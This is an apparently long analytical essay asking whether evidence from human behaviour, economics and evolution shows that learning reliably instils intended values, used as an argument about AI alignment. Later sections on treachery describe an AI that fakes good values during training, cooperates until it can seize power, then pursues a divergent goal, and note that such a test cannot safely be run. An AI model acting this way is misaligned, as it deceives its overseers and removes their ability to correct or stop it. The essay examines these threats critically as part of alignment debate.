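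Philosophers disagree about how strictly to ban bootstrapping. James Van Cleve argued that any theory strict enough to rule it out will leave us unable to know much. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also opposes a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge unsatisfactory. This dispute should make us wary of demanding evidence about the target that is wholly independent of human behaviour. We probably couldn't understand what a brain circuit does without ever observing its owner's behaviour, just as we can't check our eyesight without relying to some extent on our senses.

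Roxanne's own problem is easier to solve, because she can put a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum complains that people who recommend an independent check rarely explain what makes it independent. He suggests that part of the answer may be that the person checking would be able to see a bad result. A dipstick meets this condition, since it can come out dry while the gauge reads "full". But if Roxanne had marked the dipstick by looking at the gauge, it would largely repeat the gauge's errors, even though it is a separate instrument.

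### Choosing and testing on the same data

For years, neuroscientists made a subtler version of Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood flow in many thousands of small volumes of the brain, and researchers use those changes as a sign of activity. Suppose a team wants to know which part of the brain responds more to faces than to houses. They pick the volumes where the difference was largest, average the same measurements from those volumes, and report a large difference. Scanner readings are noisy, so some of those volumes will have scored high by luck. The average therefore exaggerates the effect and may show one where none exists.

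Researchers call this circular analysis or *double dipping*, because it uses one set of data both to choose what to measure and to measure it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues applied widely used methods to pure noise and found apparent effects. They also examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 14% were too unclear to classify, according to Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019).

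A simulation on a page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how the distortion works. The simulated brain region responds equally to two conditions, A and B, and doesn't respond to C or D. The researchers mark out the region by looking for places where A produced more activity than D, then use the same data to compare A with B. They find a statistically significant difference, though the true difference is zero, because their selection favoured places where A's reading was high by chance. When they use separate data to mark out the region, the false difference disappears. The page describes selection as blending the truth with the hypothesis, which also happens at intermediate values of c.

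Double dipping also occurs outside brain imaging. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who measure how fast some neurons fire before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by initial firing rate and see that the slow ones have sped up. But firing rates fluctuate, so a neuron that happened to be quiet during the first measurement will tend to fire faster during the second even if the treatment did nothing.

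Researchers often don't realise they are doing this. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people switching between looking at their data and testing it, sometimes for months, until they can't remember which came first. The problem has also continued since it was publicised in 2009. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that over the previous decade circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks, presenting existing knowledge as discovery. He recommends that researchers build what they already know into a benchmark model, and claim a discovery only when the data show something the model doesn't predict.

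Noosphere89's list of "ridiculously reliable" values looks like double dipping, because it seems to use the same evidence to choose the values and to show that the reward system produces them reliably. Empathy, parental instincts and revenge are among the values one would pick after noticing that nearly everyone has them. A list that included patience or fairness to strangers would probably have made the reward system look less reliable. We can't tell how reliable the system is from only the values people share most.

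The usual remedy for double dipping is to choose with one set of data and test with another, but this would only partly help the optimists. Suppose they listed values by studying people in one half of the world, then looked for the same values in the other half. If they found them, they could rule out the effect of picking favourable examples and say how widely people share those values. But this would be more evidence that human learning is consistent, not that it is accurate. Belrose's imagined anthropologist faces the same limit, because predicting that empathy and revenge will last tests only whether they persist.

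In brain imaging, new scans are enough, because researchers are asking whether an effect is real, and the random noise in one scan doesn't carry over to the next. The optimists are asking about a target, so they need a different kind of evidence as well as new data.

### "Survival of the fittest"

Biologists have faced a similar tautology objection. Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and critics asked how anyone could tell which organisms were fittest. If the fittest are those that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists often encouraged this objection by defining fitness that way. In 1968, for example, C. H. Waddington wrote that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes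 to the next generation". On this definition, one count of offspring measures both an organism's fitness and its success, much as one observation of human behaviour supplied both the target and the result.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, sided with the critics for some time. He called natural selection "almost a tautology", and in 1976 he wrote that Darwinism was a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. The NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, points out that Popper was referring to natural selection and did not doubt that evolution had happened.

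Popper withdrew the charge in 1978. In a passage reproduced in Critical Rationalism's *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010), he explains that he had been influenced by leading Darwinists who stated their own theory as a tautology but also credited it with enormous explanatory power. Since a tautology such as "All tables are tables" explains nothing, he thought something must be wrong. He now thought that biologists can state the theory in a way that is far from tautological, and that when they do, it turns out to have exceptions, which a tautology doesn't have.

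Philosophers of biology also tried to define fitness better. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mills and Beatty (1979) proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency to produce some outcome with a certain probability. A fragile glass tends to break when dropped, but it may sit safely in a cupboard for a century. Similarly, a strong and healthy deer may be very fit and still die without offspring because a tree falls on it. Under this definition, fitness is not the same as the number of offspring, so it can help explain that number.

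In a simple version of the definition, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it is more likely than not to leave more offspring. But the number of offspring isn't always a good guide. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose them all to hunger, while a bird with fewer raises hers. Variation from year to year matters too. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but after two years the first line has grown fourfold and the second only threefold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how attempts to allow for such cases led to more and more complicated definitions, and warns that some of them assume what the theory was supposed to explain.

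Even with a perfect definition of fitness, biologists would still have the problem of measuring it. In the encyclopedia's example, two populations have past offspring counts that suggest a fitness ratio of 7 to 3, but they have equal numbers of offspring in the latest generation. Perhaps the estimate was right and the latest result was due to chance, or perhaps the estimate was wrong. Earlier counts wouldn't settle the question, because they might have been due to chance too, as might any counts before them. To stop this regress, biologists need a way to judge fitness without counting offspring. They could, for instance, study how well an animal's traits suit its surroundings. If a moth settles on soot-blackened trees, a biologist can work out from its colouring how easily birds will see it, before counting its descendants.

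The philosopher Elliott Sober defends another answer. He holds that the principle that fitter organisms will probably have more descendants is a necessary truth but can still help explain things. The rules of arithmetic are also necessary truths, and we use them to explain why a shopkeeper ran out of money, but we also need facts about her income and debts, which could have been different. Optimists who wanted to make similar use of the claim that human learning produces what it produces would have to supply further facts too, including the aim of the learning.

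A theory can avoid tautology and still be impossible to refute in practice. Brady, in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged*, argues that natural selection is not a tautology in any version that recognises how organisms and their environments affect each other. He adds that most of the recent critics already understood this, and that their real complaint was that nobody could refute the theory as biologists actually applied it.

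Noosphere89's account of the reward system is also not a tautology, because like the propensity view of fitness it describes a tendency that might not appear in a particular person. But a tendency to produce a result doesn't make that result a success, just as glass doesn't succeed at anything by breaking when it hits a stone floor.

### A test for evidence about the target

The driver needs a dipstick, the brain researchers need separate scans, and the biologists need a way to judge fitness without counting offspring. In each case, the new evidence could have contradicted the old. Similarly, any evidence an optimist offers about the target of human learning must be evidence that could have contradicted what people turned out to value.

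A parent's stated hopes for a child pass this test, but "whatever most people care about" fails it. Harder cases fall between these two, and for those we have to estimate how much of the target someone copied from the result.

We can estimate this by asking what researchers would do if the two readings conflicted. Suppose a study of the brain concluded that the human reward system aims at loyalty to relatives and indifference to strangers, yet nearly everyone went out of their way to help strangers. The researchers might conclude that human learning had missed its target, or that they had misread the brain. The second conclusion would sometimes be reasonable, since brain studies can be wrong. But if they would always choose it, no matter how good the study was, they are still using behaviour to set the target.

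## Evidence from what people do

An optimist could try to avoid the circularity by taking the target from one part of human behaviour, such as what a man promises at his wedding, and the result from another, such as how he treats his wife ten years later. But inferring values from even one of these is harder than it looks, because it requires assuming something about how people turn values into actions.

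### Wanting something and being good at getting it

Computer scientists know this difficulty from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward function the agent seems to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. In this work, "reward" means what the agent wants, not the signals of the innate reward system.

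In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner p turns R into a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π, and any p and R with p(R) = π explain it perfectly.

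Suppose Anna spends her free Sundays with a lonely neighbour. If the neighbour is away, she goes to a concert, and if there is no concert either, she stays at home. Here are three accounts of her behaviour, with invented numbers.

| Account of Anna | Visit | Concert | Home | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and rational | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | Takes the available option with the highest number |
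| Unkind and anti-rational | −1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | Takes the available option with the lowest number |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |

All three Annas visit the neighbour. If the visit is cancelled, all three go to the concert, so we still can't tell them apart. The first picks it because it is the better of the two remaining options, the second because it is the worse, and the third out of habit.

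The same trick works for any planner, including a realistic one with ordinary human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give this planner the opposite reward function, the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every account of a person, there is another in which she wants the opposite and does exactly the same things. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

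More observation would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They contrast this problem with two older ones. One is that doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best, which is harmless. The other is that behaviour in one environment may fit several reward functions. Researchers can settle that by observing the agent in enough environments, but only if it always acts optimally, which humans don't.

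When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code, so kind Anna and her mirror image are about equally simple. The indifferent account is among the simplest, because it needs hardly more than a description of the behaviour. An account that matches our own judgements about when people are being irrational is probably more complicated, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer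 the greater complexity of this account as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments, but the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it.

Nobody would seriously propose the second account of Anna. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these judgements often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

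This affects the tautology objection in two ways. First, f, the method for inferring values from behaviour, has to contain such an assumption, and an optimist can choose one that favours the optimistic conclusion. Suppose a father says he wants to be patient with his children but often shouts at them. He may have learned to value patience and be bad at acting on it, or he may never have learned to value it and prefer to shout. An optimist who blames every lapse on the planner will conclude that human learning instilled excellent values, while a pessimist who blames every lapse on the reward function will conclude the opposite from the same behaviour.

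Second, the accounts predict different things once a person becomes better at getting what she wants. Kind Anna would find better ways to help her neighbour, while unkind Anna would stop visiting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a related distinction. A wrong account of a person's preferences is acceptable if it helps a machine imitate her, but understanding her motives requires the right one. The success argument also requires the right account, because it concerns what minds will do when they are far more capable than Anna.

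Even a correct description of someone's irrationality may not be enough to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Many people would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30, yet would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when agents discount the future in ways like this, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to work out which course of action would serve those preferences best.

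Researchers can identify rewards exactly if they bring in outside knowledge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one such condition, from van der Laan and colleagues: the observer knows a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation. But to know that, the observer must already know something about what the agent wants.

So behaviour can't reveal values without further assumptions, but this is less damaging than it sounds. We rarely doubt that a woman who runs from a burning house wants to live. We can reasonably assume that people are roughly competent at everyday tasks, which rules out the explanation that Anna is unkind. This assumption helps much less in cases like the father's, where people often fail to act as they intend.

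### Preferences defined by choices

Economists can avoid the question by defining what people want as whatever they choose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this approach, the theory of *revealed preference*, in *Rational Fools* (1977). If you choose x when you could have had y, the theorist says you have revealed a preference for x, and defines your utility as a numerical version of that preference. You therefore always maximise your own utility, unless your choices are inconsistent. Sen points out that in "this enchanted world of definitions" this holds equally for an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant.

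The claim that everyone is selfish has become unfalsifiable in the same way as the claim that human learning succeeded. If a woman gives away her savings, the theorist concludes that doing so best served her interests. Sen says the theory explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences only by behaviour. The idea that everyone is selfish is older than modern economics, and Sen notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against it in his sermons of the 1720s.

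Sen does not consider revealed preference completely empty, because it requires people to choose consistently. Someone who picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x has violated it. He thinks this requirement is surprisingly powerful but hard to test. People like variety, so having fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday needn't be inconsistent. When months pass between two choices, their tastes may have changed. He expected that, if polled, some economists would call the theory unfalsifiable, some would call it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some would call it plainly false.

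We can also learn little about people's motives from whether their choices are consistent. In an example from Sen's later work, a guest is offered a bowl of fruit with one apple left in it and politely takes nothing, though he would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choices look inconsistent until we learn that he likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one, so what he is doing when he takes an apple depends on what else is in the bowl.

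Choices can mislead us about what people want even when nobody is choosing out of politeness. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes a used-car buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones. She wants a good car, but she won't risk paying a good car's price for a bad one, and owners of good cars won't sell for less. She ends up buying a bad car. An observer who inferred her preferences from her purchase would conclude that she wanted a bad car.

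In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen objects that economists use one ranking of options to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Optimists who say that people "have human values" also need to say which of these they mean, because most people's conduct may be acceptable while their idea of what should be done is much better, or much worse.

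A better approach treats values as something real that behaviour gives us evidence about. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends this view and compares preferences and beliefs to unobservable things in physics, such as electrons. Physicists don't define an electron as a track in a detector, so they can ask whether a particular track is misleading. Likewise, we can ask whether a person's usual conduct misrepresents their values. This approach also allows evidence other than choices, which Sen thought economists were wrong to ignore. The most obvious such evidence is what people say.

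### What people say and what they do

If the target is what people say they ought to value and the result is how they act, the two can differ, and often do. The commenter claimed that the size of this gap doesn't bear on alignment, which seems too strict. If people nearly always lived up to their stated ideals, even when that took great sacrifice, an optimist could surely cite it as evidence.

The person who brought up human reflection in the thread took it to show that humans are fairly coherent in the sense of "coherent extrapolated volition", a phrase Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The commenter asked for an example of a world that evolution could plausibly have produced in which people lacked this coherence. The commenter argued that minds completely at odds with their own survival wouldn't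 have lasted, and that the minds we actually find are partly out of line with both evolution and their own stated ideals.

This doesn't quite answer the point about reflection, because a species could survive without reflecting on its desires, as most animals apparently do. But people's ability to reflect doesn't show that reflection overrides their desires. A drinker might pour her whisky down the sink on Sunday and buy another bottle on Monday. She sacrificed the whisky to stop herself drinking, which suggests that she doesn't simply want to drink, but the new bottle suggests that wanting to stop isn't enough.

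Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. We could say that the drinker values sobriety but has a faulty planner, so that learning gave her the right values and poor means of acting on them. Or we could say that she values drink, and that she learned to talk of sobriety, and even to perform the ritual at the sink, because other people approve. Most of us would favour the first account for an addict who has spent her savings on clinics, and the second for a politician who praises honesty and lies whenever it pays. In both cases we are relying on evidence beyond the gap between what the person professes and what they do.

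Stated values are also an unstable standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued with people about which of several choices was rational, and some participants changed their minds. People probably also adjust their ideals to suit their conduct. A man who has never given to charity, for example, has a reason to decide that charity does no good. To the extent that people do this, their ideals come partly from their conduct, and a match between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

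It is also unclear why people's stated ideals should count as what human learning was aimed at, since those ideals are among its products. A child who grows up to say that honesty matters but lies often has learned two things, and her statement shows which one she is prepared to defend in public. The comparison makes more sense for the version of the argument in which parents and society set the aim, because they usually state the same ideals to their children. By that standard, human learning more often succeeds in getting people to state the ideals than to follow them. An AI that could explain our values perfectly but followed them only some of the time would be a similar result.

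### Comparing one person with another

Another way to avoid the circularity is to use one person's values to judge what another person does. For example, we can ask whether Bob would like what Sally did with the future if he had to hand control of it to her. Bob's values are a standard that Sally's could fail to meet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such comparisons in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, where he asks whether the usual arguments for expecting AIs to be misaligned with humans would also show that humans are misaligned with each other.

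The argument he examines is that two sets of values can recommend the same things in ordinary life but very different things under extreme optimisation, when someone searches a huge range of possibilities for the best one. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile in this way, so a future shaped by values that lack one important element, such as a dislike of boredom, might be worth almost nothing. If this is right, an AI with slightly wrong values would be disastrous if it became powerful enough. A common example is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

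Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to any kind of mind with slightly wrong values. Some of his friends would be content with a universe that repeated one perfect experience for ever, or one in which people lived in convincing simulations. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of worthless futures. If Carlsmith's friends kept these views after careful thought, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky. Two full egoists, Bob and Sally, have the same problem in a simpler form, because each wants things only for themselves.

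The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, illustrates this with moral theories. A utilitarian and a religious believer agree that we should give to the poor and shouldn't steal from them, because everyone developed their theories from the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, Alexander jokes, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us spend all our time singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds the example of classical and negative utilitarians, who often think alike and read the same blogs. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would aim for an empty one.

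One reply is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar bodies, genes and, in large part, upbringings, which AIs don't share, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make humans agree.

His examples seriously weaken Noosphere89's claim that over 95% of humans share the same basic values. The claim may be true at the level of empathy and parental instincts, but we would expect people to agree on ordinary cases even if their values would diverge in extreme ones. The comparison between people isn't circular, and it could have favoured the optimists, but so far it does so only for conditions that people are used to.

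Carlsmith thinks that very many people would use enormous power far better than a paperclip maximiser would, and that we should be wary of making so much depend on who would do what with whole galaxies. This creates some difficulty for pessimists, because if most people would use such power tolerably well despite their differences, then values don't have to match exactly, and an AI with roughly human values might be tolerable too. Pessimists can answer that an AI may differ from all of us far more than we differ from one another. Optimists can't refute that answer by comparing people with people, because the comparison never includes a mind with a different architecture or a different kind of upbringing.

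There is also very little evidence about what people would do with such power. The examples are thought experiments, and we make our guesses about them without ever having been in a similar situation.

### Conduct without consequences

The commenter in the thread argued that influence, freedom and relationships are useful whatever else people value, so most people act in ways that preserve them, such as not killing anyone. Better evidence, in the commenter's view, would come from how people behave when they can do as they like without serious consequences from others. The commenter admitted that such situations are rarely documented, partly because documentation tends to bring consequences, but guessed that people are "not reliably lovely" in them. The commenter also cautioned that people who escape all consequences may be unusual, since doing so usually takes effort.

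Experimenters can reduce the sampling problem by putting ordinary people in such a situation without asking them. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues reported what may be the largest such experiment. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries, according to the University of Michigan School of Information (2019). They took each wallet to the reception of a bank, theatre, museum, hotel, police station or similar institution, told an employee they had found it around the corner, and left in a hurry.

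As The Economist describes them, the wallets were transparent card cases. Each contained a key, a shopping list in the local language and three identical business cards with a fictitious local man's name and an email address unique to that wallet. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency. The researchers then waited to see who would write to the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.14, and employees reported 72% of them, according to Scientific American. The presence of witnesses or security cameras made no difference. The University of Zurich says many academic economists, like the general public, had expected people to return fewer of the wallets that contained a lot of money. Cohn thinks the opposite happened because people care more about seeing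 themselves as honest than about a short-term gain.

Unlike the circular argument, this result measures behaviour against a target that was fixed in advance, returning property to its owner, and that employees could have missed. Most people who were asked predicted that employees would return wallets less often as the temptation grew, but they returned them more often. If only fear of being caught had kept employees honest, witnesses and cameras should have mattered, and it's hard to see why a larger sum would have made them more honest. The wallet study is better evidence than anything in the thread for Noosphere89's view that good conduct comes mainly from inside people and not from social incentives.

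But nearly half of the wallets with money went unreported. We can't tell how many of those employees stole the money, forgot about the wallet or couldn't be bothered to write an email. The low reporting rate for empty wallets, which held little to steal, suggests that effort mattered a lot. Employees were also at work, and someone had just watched them accept the wallet. As Scientific American notes, we can't infer from the study what a passer-by would do with a wallet lying in the street.

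Rates of reporting also varied greatly between countries. Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows* lists Switzerland and Norway at the top and Peru, Morocco and China at the bottom. Some of the variation may reflect how readily receptionists email strangers more than how honest they are. But people in all these countries have roughly the same innate reward system, so the differences must come largely from culture and institutions. This counts against the claim that the reward system and weak genetic priors settle people's values by the age of 25.

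Evidence from laboratory experiments is less flattering. In a *dictator game*, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Many people give something, and economists at first tended to see this as a sign of real concern for others. In 2007 the economist John List published a version in which participants could also take money from the stranger. Far fewer people gave anything, and many took money.

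Like the guest with the fruit bowl, participants were responding to what else they could have done, since giving still cost them the same and was just as useful to the stranger. When the worst option is to give nothing, a person can avoid looking mean by making a small gift. If taking the stranger's money is the worst option, they can feel decent by leaving it alone. A researcher who had run only the original game might have concluded that people value sharing with strangers, and would have been wrong about how they would behave after a small change in the rules.

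Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published a related experiment in the same year, on what they called "moral wiggle room". Participants chose between two options, each of which set a payment for them and a payment for someone else. When they could see both payments, most gave up a little money so that the other person would get more. In another version, the other person's payment was hidden, but participants could reveal it at no cost by pressing a button. Many took the larger payment for themselves without pressing it, and fewer people chose fairly than in the first version.

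Sen's distinction between two motives for helping others suggests why. He calls it *sympathy* when concern for others directly affects your own welfare, as when knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick. *Commitment* doesn't depend on your own welfare. Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that the two differ in a person's reason for acting, not in how much better off she expects to be. When the suffering is in plain view, a sympathetic person and a committed person may do exactly the same things. But the sympathetic person can also spare herself distress by not finding out, which wouldn't help someone who is committed to treating others fairly. Giving people a chance to avoid finding out therefore distinguishes motives that look the same in ordinary conduct.

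Concern for self-image could reconcile the wallet results with those of the laboratory games. An employee who keeps a stranger's wallet with cash in it can hardly avoid seeing himself as a thief, and the more cash it holds, the harder that is to avoid. But a participant who leaves a button alone can tell herself that she has harmed nobody. If this explanation is right, human values generalise in a fairly specific way: people's good behaviour extends to new situations that make wrongdoing obvious, and extends much less well to situations that offer an excuse.

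None of these experiments comes close to removing every consequence. Participants in a laboratory know that researchers will record what they do, even if nobody learns their names. The sums are small, and participants go home to families, employers and neighbours who expect certain things of them. Someone who returns $94 because keeping it would make him feel like a thief might feel differently if the sum would change his life, or if he had so much power that nobody could ever call him a thief. Experimenters can't give anyone that much power to find out.

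### Why people rarely betray each other

Noosphere89 also argued that humans very rarely make a treacherous turn. Noosphere89 took this as evidence that it is very difficult to produce a human who would, and as evidence against the fear that an AI might fake good values during training.

The commenter replied that the rarity of treachery is evidence only if treachery would help people achieve a wide range of goals. Pessimists worry that an AI will end up with a goal somewhat different from the intended one, cooperate with people until it can seize power, do whatever it must to seize it, and then use that power to pursue its goal. But Noosphere89's imagined person, who starts killing members of their own group after 25 years, gains almost nothing by it, and nobody had claimed that AIs would become nasty at random.

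Very few people are ever in a position to gain enormous power by betraying others. The commenter said that those few sometimes do. But even they usually do better by keeping their word, or at least by not getting caught breaking it, because they will need other people's cooperation later. This is as true of psychopaths as of anyone else, so we should expect a long record of good behaviour from loyal people and from most disloyal ones.

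Noosphere89's evidence leaves out how many people had the opportunity to betray others for a large gain. Suppose that ten people in a city of a million commit such a betrayal. If a thousand had the opportunity, only one in a hundred took it, and people are very trustworthy. If only twenty had the opportunity, half of them took it. Betrayal is equally rare in both cases, so we would have to count the opportunities to tell them apart, and neither side in the thread tried to.

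History records many generals who could have seized power, some of whom did. But a high rate of betrayal among them wouldn't show that ordinary people would behave the same way, because people who reach such positions have often worked hard to get there and may be more ambitious than most. Even the most successful tyrants have also faced constraints, since they depend on soldiers and officials who could turn on them, and they grow old. As Carlsmith observes, humans have never had to deal with one agent taking over everything and rearranging it to suit itself.

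The commenter thought this also limits what we can learn from successful predictions about people. In the thread, Noosphere89 had appealed to an imagined anthropologist of 100,000 years ago. The commenter agreed that such a person might have predicted that empathy for one's group would last, but mainly because it helps people keep their influence over what happens to them. Such reasoning works while influence is hard to keep, but it is little help in predicting what an agent would want if it could keep its influence easily, because such an agent could want almost anything without losing it.

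Ideally, we would test how a mind behaves once nobody can stop it. The commenter pointed out that we can't run this test on an AI while keeping the ability to disempower it, since that ability is an extreme constraint on its behaviour. If we gave up that ability and the AI behaved badly, it would be too late to use the result.

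## Evidence from evolutionary theory

Biologists can describe what natural selection favours without knowing what people care about. It favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, in moths and bacteria as much as in humans. We can therefore treat fitness as the target and ask whether people pursue it, without settling the answer in advance. People who have tried this disagree, mainly because they mean different things by evolution's target.

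### Fitness as a target

The LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala gives a simple example of fitness in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. In the example, light-coloured moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each, and 1% survive to breed, so the moths' fitness is 300 × 0.01, or 3. A gene for dark colouring that raises survival to 1.33% gives its carriers a fitness of 4. If the two kinds of moth start equally common, the dark ones will make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

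A biologist can work out which behaviour would best spread a moth's genes without knowing what moths want. In principle, a biologist could also work out which way of life would best spread a person's genes, then check whether people live that way. The comparison isn't circular, because people might not live that way. Nor does it face the objection that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology, because the question is whether people try to raise their fitness, not whether the fittest survive.

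### Contraception

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI, think that humans clearly fail this test. In a passage quoted in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, Soares says that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have reasoned that these activities would spread their genes. Humans can, but that didn't become their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms. Soares expects an AI's good behaviour to break down similarly once the AI becomes much more capable.

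In a passage that Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky says that humans diverged from fitness long after they took up farming, when contraception and many other technologies arrived within a very short time by the standards of natural selection. If he is right, a mind's goals can seem to match its target for thousands of years and then stop matching within a few generations.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares answered readers who doubted that humans fail to pursue fitness. He asked them to imagine an offer to kill them and use their atoms to promote their genes. Someone who cared only about fitness would think this wonderful, but most of us find it abhorrent. He also addressed the reply that people care about having children, which seems fairly close to caring about fitness.

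In a LessWrong comment on Soares's essay (So8res, 2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky said she knew people who based all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. She thought others would follow in time, because contraception favours the genes of people who want children for their own sake. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that, by her own account, such people are a small minority today.

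Ben Pace, another commenter, suggested that a woman who wanted to maximise her fitness could have doctors remove most of her eggs and pay other women to carry the children. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. Tekofsky objected that society would punish anyone who tried. Rob Bensinger pointed out that richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so raising many poor children with few options might be a better way to spread one's genes than raising a few happy ones. Most parents would recoil from this idea, but someone who cared only about fitness would find it tempting.

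These examples are strong evidence that most people don't try to maximise their fitness, but Pope thinks there is a special reason for this. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that made people value it. He compares expecting such circuits to appear anyway to trying to land a plane at a particular airport only by changing the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

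James Payor replied that gradient descent is just as insensitive as evolution to how a mind gets its results, since it only makes whichever small changes improve the score. He also doubted that ancestral humans lacked any idea of having many descendants or a powerful family. Another LessWrong commenter said he would have more descendants if a simple wish for grandchildren replaced all his motives, and that the same was probably true of his ancestors. Wanting grandchildren requires no knowledge of genetics, so if he is right, the missing concept explains only part of the failure.

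### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the pessimists should be looking at the species instead of at individuals. He measures success roughly by the number of copies of human genes, and says that if a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. For Cannell, failure would mean that a species became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. If that happened often, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by the ancestors of elephants, but we have found none.

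The LessWrong user TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to other genes* in the population, not genes that become numerous as such. Suppose gene A makes its carriers slightly more fertile, but every copy of it makes the whole species slightly less fertile. Gene B has the opposite effects. In a habitat that is already full, A will spread and B will disappear, even if this drives the species to extinction. Another commenter objected that, by this measure, a gene could get a perfect score by cutting a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it. But this counts against the measure only if we assume that evolution is supposed to keep species alive, which TekhneMakre did not assume. Cannell replied that A could fail in the long run by spreading too well, which creates pressure at the level of larger groups to protect against such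 genes. TekhneMakre answered that selection between groups is far weaker than selection among the genes within a species.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell said that many individuals in every species fail to reproduce, and that selection could not work otherwise. He compared a species to a corporation, which mostly pursues profit even if its new ideas come from rivalry among its employees. TekhneMakre answered that many people would obviously have more children if they tried to, and that few men show much interest in donating sperm. Cannell replied that he knew of men who had gone to great lengths to father children by donation, and that some had broken the law. TekhneMakre agreed that such men probably do pursue fitness, but said there are very few of them.

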